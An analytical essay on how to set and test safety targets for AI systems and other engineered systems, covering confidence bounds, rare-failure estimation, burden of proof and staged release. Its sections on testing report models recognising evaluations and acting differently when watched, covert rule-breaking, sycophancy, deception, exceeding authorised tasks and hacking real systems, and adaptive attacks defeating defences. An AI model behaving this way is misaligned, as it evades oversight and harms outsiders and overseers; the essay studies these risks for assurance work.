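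Most of this evidence came after Waymo opened its service to the public. Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving couldn't provide it beforehand. Waymo relies on a safety case when deciding to release new software, then uses crash data to check whether the safety case was sound. A rule that required 95% confidence about deaths before the first paying passenger would have kept the cars off the road and prevented anyone from gathering the evidence that they cause far fewer serious injuries.

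### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

A chatbot may answer more requests in a day than its developer could test in a year. If it does something dangerous once in 10 million requests, a test of 5,000 requests has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the behaviour, but it will occur about 100 times in a billion requests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to happen.

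In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses the randomness in a language model's answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the same request can produce different answers. A tester can use those probabilities, or repeated sampling, to estimate the chance that a given request produces a dangerous answer, even if that answer never appears in the test. Jones and colleagues call this the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest such probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set. If *p*<sub>max</sub> is the highest value among *n* requests, then approximately

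$$-\ln\left(-\ln p_{\max}\right)=a+b\ln n$$

and the tester can estimate *a* and *b* from the most dangerous requests in a small test.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the worst of 1,000 requests has a 1 in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the tenth worst has a 1 in 100 million chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 is a rough guide to the worst of 100. A tenfold increase in requests has then taken the exponent from −8 to −6, which is three-quarters of its previous size, and the formula repeats that step:

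| Number of requests | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

A developer could use 1,000 harmless-looking tests to forecast that a million requests would probably include one with a real chance of causing trouble. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and acting to gain power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained.

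These forecasts are still extrapolations, which magnify small errors. If the tenth-worst request in the example really had a 1 in 10 million chance, the forecast for a million requests would be 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 340. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the first 1,000.

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested several methods for estimating how often a language model produces a rare word. They used models small enough to run on about 4 billion random inputs, which let them measure the frequencies of certain words, some as rare as once in a billion inputs. They then used each method to estimate those frequencies from about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, in which the tester searches for inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects for having favoured them, gave the best results. Extrapolating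 from the model's internal calculations did less well, but still better than counting how often the word appeared. The models were tiny, and Wu and Hilton specified exactly how often each input would occur, which no chatbot developer can do.

Methods of this kind suit a reliability target better than a confidence target. They can replace an estimate of zero with a more realistic figure, which a developer could use to find and fix problems before release. But the evidence for the figure is thin for rare requests, which is where the regulator needs it. A margin of error calculated from the fitted line accounts for chance variation in the test, but not for the possibility that rare requests stop following the line. It depends on the line continuing to hold, much as the calculation for 60 injector triggers depended on the bell curve.

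### When 5,000 tests count for less

All the filter calculations so far assume 5,000 independent requests that resemble real ones. With language models, that assumption can fail in several ways, some of which undermine a reliability target as much as a confidence target.

Test requests often resemble each other. A developer who needs 5,000 may write 100 and ask a language model to reword each of them 50 times. If the filter catches one wording of an idea, it will probably catch the others, so the later wordings add little. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent tests that such a set is worth. With *m* wordings of each idea and a correlation of *ρ* between the results for two wordings, it is

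$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With *m* = 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 requests provide about as much information as 463 independent ones. If the filter misses none of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 0.0065, ten times the bound for 5,000 independent requests.

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage of text. Evan Miller of Anthropic showed in 2024 that allowing for this made the error bars on some popular benchmarks more than three times as wide. In 2025, Sam Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formula for error bars also greatly understates uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model makes no mistakes, the formula gives an error bar of zero, however short the test is.

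Correlation mainly harms a confidence target. It makes each test result less dependable, although the observed miss rate would still be right on average over many tests with freshly chosen ideas. Correlation also harms a reliability target based on the expected failure probability. With no misses and a uniform prior, that probability is 0.0002 for 5,000 independent requests but about 0.002 for 463, which is above the filter's limit. For both targets, the remedy is to count ideas instead of wordings, which testers can do if they record where the requests came from.

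Attackers cause a worse problem, because they look for the requests that a filter misses. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests may have accurately measured how often old attacks succeeded, but that rate was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

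When a system fails far more often under attack than in testing, reliability targets and confidence targets are equally undermined. A filter that misses 4 in 10,000 requests from a fixed list but 9 in 10 from a skilled attacker fails a limit of 1 in 1,000 against that attacker, whether or not the limit must be met with 95% confidence.

Testers can get a more useful figure by counting attackers rather than attempts. If 59 independent experts each spend a week trying to get past the safeguards and all fail, the formula behind the nuclear 59-run rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such experts would succeed in a week. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers, and 4 of 339 participants (1.2%) got through all eight levels. A similar calculation puts the 95% upper bound at about 2.7%. The participants had more than 300,000 exchanges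 with the model, so the success rate per exchange would be far smaller. However, these volunteers may not resemble real criminals.

Developers also change their models, sometimes within days of testing them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

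When only the model changes, a chatbot developer can rerun 5,000 automated requests overnight, but Waymo can't redrive 271 million miles. Rerunning the tests restores both the reliability estimate and the confidence bound. It doesn't help when people start using the model differently or when a failure occurs that nobody thought to test for, so those possibilities belong in the assumption doubt.

Some models may be able to tell that they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were from evaluations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

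Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is evidence that some models do. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research described training that reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. After the training, the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it was aware of the test and more if it was unaware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model is used outside tests.

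To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at its normal rate in the rest, then

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}}{1-r}$$

For a model that passes every test it recognises, an observed failure rate of 0.4% would mean a true rate of 0.8% if it recognised half the tests, and 4% if it recognised nine in ten. If it recognised them all, the observed rate would be zero whatever the true rate was. Neither a reliability target nor a confidence target can correct for this error, because both rely on the observed failure count. A longer test would tighten the confidence bound without making it more accurate.

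How much a model's ability to detect testing weakens the results depends on the kind of system. A simple classifier that only scores text for harmful content has no evident way to behave differently when tested, so its measured miss rate is fairly safe from this problem, though attackers could still raise it. The problem is most serious for models that can reason about their situation and for behaviour they might have reason to hide. Testers can reduce it by copying real tasks closely or by examining records of actual use, but if a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks anyone is checking, they also need evidence about what it believed during the test.

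## Who bears the burden when the evidence is inconclusive

Tests often end without showing either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. Suppose the developer of the filter that may miss at most 1 in 1,000 harmful requests tests it on 5,000 of them. If it misses none or 1, the developer has shown with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. If it misses 10 or more, a critic can show with 95% confidence that it doesn't. If it misses between 2 and 9, neither can show their case with that confidence, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

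### Two defaults

American law assigns the burden of proof differently for drugs and dietary supplements. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The maker of a dietary supplement can usually sell it without approval, and the FDA has to show that it is unsafe to remove it from the market.

If regulators treated AI filters like supplements, a developer could keep using a filter that had missed 9 requests in 5,000, nearly twice the permitted rate. A filter whose true miss rate is twice the limit would pass that test about 46% of the time. If regulators treated filters like drugs, 2 misses in 5,000 would keep a filter out of use. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of the drug rule is a rule-out standard, under which stronger safeguards apply unless the developer can show that a model hasn't reached the capability threshold.

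The default also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. If restrictions have to wait for proof of danger, a developer with a bad product does best by testing little or not at all. In a test of 5,000, a filter that misses 5 in 1,000 would almost certainly make the 10 misses needed to prove it dangerous. In a test of 100, 2 misses would be enough, but the filter would have only a 9% chance of making that many. A rule-out standard removes the advantage of testing less, as a confidence target does.

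Rule-out standards also have a loophole when the test measures an ability. Every failure by the model counts in the developer's favour, so a poor test makes the model look safe. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But failure on a weak test is little evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a developer also has to show that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it.

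A developer can also skip the argument and apply the safeguards. That protects the public, although everyone then knows less about the model.

### How the stakes set the confidence level

Anyone willing to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes can calculate a confidence level instead of borrowing the customary 95%. Let *C* be the probability, in the decision-maker's judgement, that a system is safe. Releasing it brings a gain of *G* if it is safe and a loss of *L* if it isn't, both compared with keeping it back. Release is worthwhile on average if

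$$C\,G>(1-C)\,L,\qquad\text{so}\quad C>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

If a wrong release costs 99 times what a right one gains, then *L* = 99*G*, and *C* has to be more than 99%.

| Cost of a wrong release, as a multiple of the gain from a right one | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

A 95% confidence requirement therefore fits a product whose wrong release would do 19 times as much harm as a right release would do good. The assessor who was 87.5% sure of the filter after 2 misses in 5,000 should release it only if the harm would be less than 7 times the good.

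A rule that restricts a system only once someone has shown with 95% confidence that it is dangerous makes sense only if a needless restriction does 19 times as much harm as a wrong release. Criminal courts reason this way about punishment. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91% confidence in guilt. Few people would apply his ratio to a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

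The formula also applies to measures less drastic than withholding a model. If omitting needed safeguards would be 99 times as bad as adding needless ones, a developer should add them whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the model needs them.

Developers can usually delay a release to run more tests instead of abandoning it. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would do harm equal to 99 times a year's benefits, and another month of tests would settle whether the system is safe. Waiting gives up a twelfth of a year's benefits, so the harm is 1,188 times the benefits lost by waiting, and the developer should release immediately only if it is more than 99.9% sure the system is safe. If the tests would expose an unsafe system only half the time, the ratio falls to 594 and the required confidence to 99.8%. If no test could reveal anything more, waiting gains nothing, so the choice is between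 releasing now and never releasing, and the required confidence is 99%.

*C* is a degree of belief, so the 95% from a frequentist test can't simply take its place.

A harder problem is who chooses *L* and *G*. A company that would collect the whole gain but bear only a tenth of the harm would use a loss-to-gain ratio of 9.9 instead of 99, and release at 91% confidence. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the figures. But a critic can also justify stopping almost any release by imagining a large enough loss. If the loss from a wrong release were a million times the gain, the formula would require 99.9999% confidence, which nobody could honestly claim about an AI model.

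### Acting on "cannot rule out"

AI developers have several times added safeguards before they had proof of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 together. It concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3, the stronger protections in its policy, but it couldn't conclude the same about Opus 4. In one trial, participants who used Opus 4 to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as a comparison group that had only the internet. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, but it applied the protections anyway, adding classifiers to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

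The drawbacks were modest. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of these classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. The precaution protected people only where the classifiers ran, which didn't include the contractor platforms. OpenAI made a similar choice that July, when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

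By February 2026, Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with bad goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

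The most consequential example so far is OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

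Eleven days later, these restrictions were still holding up a significant number of research jobs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, partly because of Astra and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

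On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system.

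If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent those 25 days working with a Critical model under its ordinary rules. One correct alarm doesn't prove the default is right, since a company that restricted every model would also have restricted Astra. But OpenAI based its doubt in August on specific test results, and three and a half weeks was enough to resolve it.

After establishing what Astra could do, OpenAI still had to decide whether to release it. On September 1, the company also judged its safeguards good enough for release. One reason was a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Yet within four weeks the company had shelved the planned October release of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*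 (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

Failing to meet the company's standard was enough to count against GPT-6.1 Astra, without proof that the model would cause a disaster. The reassuring results from September did not predict how this version would perform, which is a reason to require developers to make a new case for each version.

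### Right about the risk, without showing it

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". In a review published in May, METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of unaided work that the tests were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. As METR pointed out, the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as someone who put it at zero. If missing safeguards would do 99 times as much harm as needless ones, safeguards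 are justified once the chance exceeds 1%, and an answer of "unlikely" doesn't show whether the respondent put it above or below that level. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had rated the model lower on reflection. In fact, one of them never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up on only the worrying answers, any changes were bound to make the model look safer.

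Staff also read in the survey's opening line that it would help rule the threshold in or out, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people could judge such things reliably even with neutral wording. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose only the overall direction could still speed up research enormously, which could lead to the dangers Anthropic was concerned about.

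METR accepted the "very low" rating because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. Anthropic made its decision in February, before those months of use. Excusing the decision because the model turned out to be harmless would reward the developer for luck. A strict rule-out standard would have held Anthropic to the evidence it had in February, which fell short on METR's assessment.

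### A rating that rose because of doubt

Anthropic's August report raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model misuses its access to important systems, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

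One of the incidents happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published the raised rating in August, before it had studied the records of those runs, and published its investigation in October. A rule-out standard requires a developer to raise the rating before looking for the explanation.

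In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". That wording states the estimate and the doubt separately, much as a confidence target does, while the August change combined them in one rating. Someone who reads only the word "low" in August can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or is just less sure of its size.

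Zvi thought the uncertainty would justify a "low" rating even if he accepted all of Anthropic's main arguments. He also noticed a simpler reason for that rating, which is that the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, and Anthropic rated one part, the risk that someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave, as "low".

He was less persuaded by arguments that Anthropic would have noticed anything seriously wrong. A lack of reported incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone was in a position to report them. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a review that OpenAI's troubles had prompted.

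The August report also rated automated research as "low", where February's had said "very low". Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, as a news story carried by the trading platform Webull noted. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the reason, that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A nearly perfect score shows that a model is at least that good but can't show that it falls short of a higher threshold. Other measures gave conflicting results for the unreleased Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, which Zvi took to be about a month's progress, but it scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers.

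Under a rule-out standard, METR's doubt in November about whether these models had already crossed the early warning threshold would have been enough to require action.

The two companies responded differently to their doubts. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out that the threshold had been reached. Anthropic raised a rating but, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), didn't slow its development broadly. Axios reported Anthropic's explanation that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true, but the 141,006 cases of unintended internet access are a reason to ask for evidence.

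A developer can also get around a rule-out standard by changing the threshold. Until May, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but says they don't meet the new definition. The company made the change to track the danger better, and the new definition may well do that, but the old threshold would have been much harder to rule out. Zvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model that looks harmless crosses it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them while a decision is pending.

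Outside reviewers can hold a company to its burden of proof only if they see enough of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find gaps in its argument but can't easily discover evidence that the developer left out.

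### What each mistake costs

The first argument against rule-out standards is that they deprive people who would have used the system well. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI admitted that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security flaws. Its safeguards may also interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to security. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders before attackers get similar tools. If this is right, a month's delay loses more than a month's benefits, because some flaws that defenders would have fixed will remain when attackers get those tools.

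False alarms will also be common if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a rule-out standard restricts both of them along with 20 harmless ones. Ten of every eleven alarms are then false, and a company's staff may stop taking them seriously. The standard is still worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than 10 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one.

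Anthropic argues in its policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that a lone pause could make the world less safe. When a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding one back prevents little harm. It also gives up little benefit, because customers can use the competitor's model, so the multiple in the stakes calculation may hardly change. The argument is stronger if the careful developer would use its lead to make other companies safer. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, they all release their models. Anthropic tries to correct for this by rating each risk twice, once by how much its models add to the risk from everyone else's, and once as if the whole industry had models and practices like its own.

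The argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it can usually make up for a delay, while nobody can recall a stolen model or undo a pandemic. Most of the people harmed by a wrong release would have had no say in it. The developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, so it can resolve the doubt far more cheaply than an outsider could. OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Lehane, its head of global affairs, writes that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and that the company will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

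More testing also carries risks. The Mythos 5 runs that affected outsiders were part of a safety test, and the institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer must first try hard to bring it out, so the test environment needs strong safeguards before anyone knows whether the model requires them.

The argument for a rule-out standard is strongest where acting on a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI already has such a rule internally. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time. Classifiers like those on Opus 4 impose a larger burden, but still a small one compared with the harm they guard against. Keeping a useful model off the market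 for a year is a much larger burden, and weighing it against the potential harm can favor either release or delay. If no available test could show that a model is below a threshold, a rule-out standard for release would amount to a ban, and a regulator would have to justify it as a ban.

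## Rules that combine the two targets

A rule that sets both a failure rate and a confidence level involves a trade-off, because a developer with a fixed amount of evidence can claim a lower failure rate only with less confidence. Engineers handle this trade-off in several ways, though they don't always record the confidence level.

### Claiming less than the evidence suggests

At Sizewell B, reviewers could relax the protection software's limit from 1 failure in 10,000 demands to 1 in 1,000 partly because a simpler hardware system, for which they could claim higher reliability, backed up the software. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), the regulators accepted the weaker figure because of the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the program. Realistic testing supported that figure at high confidence only after the reactor had been licensed.

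An assessor can be more confident in a claim, without any new evidence, by claiming a lower SIL. In the log-normal example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an assessor who is only 67% sure that the system is SIL 2 or better is 99.9% sure that it is SIL 1 or better.

But a one-level discount isn't always enough. If the spread *σ* of the assessor's uncertainty is 1.7 instead of 0.9, they can be only about 64% sure of SIL 1, and the expected failure probability is 0.23, too high for any SIL. A fixed discount works only if somebody has checked how large the doubt is. At Sizewell, nobody clearly stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or what they did about the remaining doubt. A rule requiring 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would have made them state both.

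### More confidence for worse harm

Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that people seem to expect stronger proof for higher SILs. US rocket regulators have written rules along these lines. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a flight termination system, which destroys a rocket that goes off course, to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. A later notice in the Federal Register grades the requirements by the average number of casualties a foreseeable failure would cause outside the areas the operator controls. Above 0.01 casualties, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a "reduced reliability" system is enough.

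A regulator could grade the confidence level for AI systems in the same way without adding much testing. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of failure-free tests required from 2,995 to 6,905.

Tightening the limit as well as demanding more confidence may count the same harm twice. Suppose a failure of system A is ten times as harmful as a failure of system B, and the regulator has already made A's limit ten times stricter. If each system is five times worse than its limit, the expected harm per use is the same for both, so severity alone gives no reason to demand more confidence in A. There would be a better reason if nobody could withdraw A or repair the damage once the mistake was discovered, because that would increase the loss in the stakes calculation.

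### Several limits, each with its own confidence

A single limit, at any confidence level, does not restrict how bad the system could be if the claim is wrong, and it is sometimes very bad. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

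*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, June 2025) gives an example much like the earlier one about aircraft software. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100, a passenger on a brand-new model accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the worse models.

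Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, a looser limit that the developer can support with more confidence and on different grounds. An engineer might say that even if the rate isn't below 1 in 10 million, other facts show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The backup claim would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see one, and Strigini thinks they are right.

Suppose a developer has confidence *c*<sub>1</sub> that the failure rate is at most *q*<sub>1</sub>, a higher confidence *c*<sub>2</sub> that it is at most a looser limit *q*<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to *c*<sub>*n*</sub>. The highest expected failure probability that fits these claims is

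$$c_1q_1+(c_2-c_1)q_2+\dots+(c_n-c_{n-1})q_n+(1-c_n)$$

With one claim, this is the bound *x* + *y* − *xy* from earlier. The table applies it to a filter, with invented figures:

| Claims about the miss rate | Highest expected miss rate |
|---|---|
| 95% sure it is at most 1 in 10,000 | 0.050 |
| Also 99% sure it is at most 1 in 100 | 0.0105 |
| Also 99.9% sure it is at most 1 in 10 | 0.0024 |

Two modest backup claims reduce the bound by a factor of about 20. If the developer instead made the main claim ten times stricter without adding backup claims, the bound would stay at 0.050.

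The evidence for a backup claim can be simple. A company could send a known harmful request through every route to its model each hour and raise an alarm if the filter didn't block it. This test would reveal that someone had switched the filter off, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but it wouldn't show whether the filter misses 1 in 10,000 requests or 1 in 1,000.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, report that even modest backup claims improve the bounds a developer can claim in early operation. Backup claims matter less later, because a long run without failures also rules out the high failure rates they exclude.

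### Releasing in stages

A developer can get such a run by releasing the system to a few users first and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company thinks its new system is 90% likely to fail on 1 request in 100,000, 9% likely to fail on 1 in 1,000, and 1% likely to fail on 1 in 10. After *n* requests without a failure, the company multiplies the probability of each rate *p* by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that a system with that rate would handle *n* requests without failing, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

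| Requests without a failure | Fails 1 in 10 | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 100,000 | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 0.005% | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0.00010 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.000045 |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.07% | 99.9% | 0.000011 |

As in the Sizewell calculations, the first few successes help most. Here, 50 successful requests nearly eliminate the worst possibility and cut the expected failure probability by a factor of ten.

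If the company accepts a 5% chance of any failure in each stage, it can begin with about 500 requests and, if all goes well, continue with stages of about 1,150, 3,270, and 5,050. After that the stages stop growing, because even the best system it considers possible has a 5% chance of failing within about 5,100 requests. The chance of at least one failure in the first four stages is about 18.5%, so a regulator would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk in each stage.

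Few companies could defend such detailed beliefs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in their 2022 paper, ask the assessor only for *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults and so never fails. They assume the worst about everything else. If the next stage is *k* times as long as all the operation so far, the chance of getting through it without an accident is at least

$$\min_{0\le u\le1}\frac{P+(1-P)\,u^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,u}$$

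where *u* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The worst case again lies between a very bad system and a very good one.

To be 95% sure of getting through a stage as long as all past operation, the assessor needs to have been 82% sure at the outset that the system was free of dangerous faults. The initial confidence needed rises to 92% for a stage five times as long and to 95% for one 100 times as long. In that last case, past operation has added almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

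Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that the record supports. A growing fleet reaches it sooner. With *k* = 5, a year of safe driving by a fleet of fixed size supports five more years. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate throughout, total driving grows with the square of time, and the first year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years.

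In one example, a company with a new self-driving car is 80% sure that it has at most one accident per 100 million km, and wants to be 90% sure of having no accidents during its trial. These figures allow *k* = 3. The company runs one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after. The 13 car-months without an accident then support three times as many, 39 more, which is enough to run the nine cars for another 4.3 months. The calculation works only for a trial short enough that an accident rate that low is practically zero.

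Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, thinks this is roughly how aircraft certification works in practice. A new type enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests have to support its safety for only the first six months or so, rather than its whole life. Experience from those months then supports the next six, and the airlines can ground the fleet if something goes wrong.

The 2022 method is less useful for a popular chatbot, which will certainly make some mistakes, because a single accident erases all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues find that reasonable early on, when an accident strongly suggests that the original claim was wrong, but not later, when even a safe system will have had one. The developer then needs ordinary failure counts, like those for Waymo's crashes.

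The initial doubt also affects how quickly the record helps. In an example from *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), someone is 80% sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. They need about 1,000 demands without an accident before they can rely on even the weaker bound of 1 in 10,000.

### When the system or its use changes

These calculations assume that neither the system nor the demands on it change. A record of safe driving in summer doesn't represent winter driving, and a chatbot's later users may behave differently from its first ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 accepts a service record only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

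Their alternative is for the developer to argue that the new version, or the new setting, is no worse than the old one, and to state how confident they are of that. The old record then still counts as evidence, but with less weight. The strength of the argument depends on what changed. If a company adds a second filter that can only block more requests, any request that gets past both would also have got past the first, so the miss rate can't rise unless the new filter interferes with the old one. The argument is weaker for a bug fix, because some fixes introduce new bugs.

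Retraining a model probably gives the weakest grounds for reusing earlier data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning software is likely to be infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. The good results that OpenAI's Astra had in September didn't carry over to the next version, which supports that caution.

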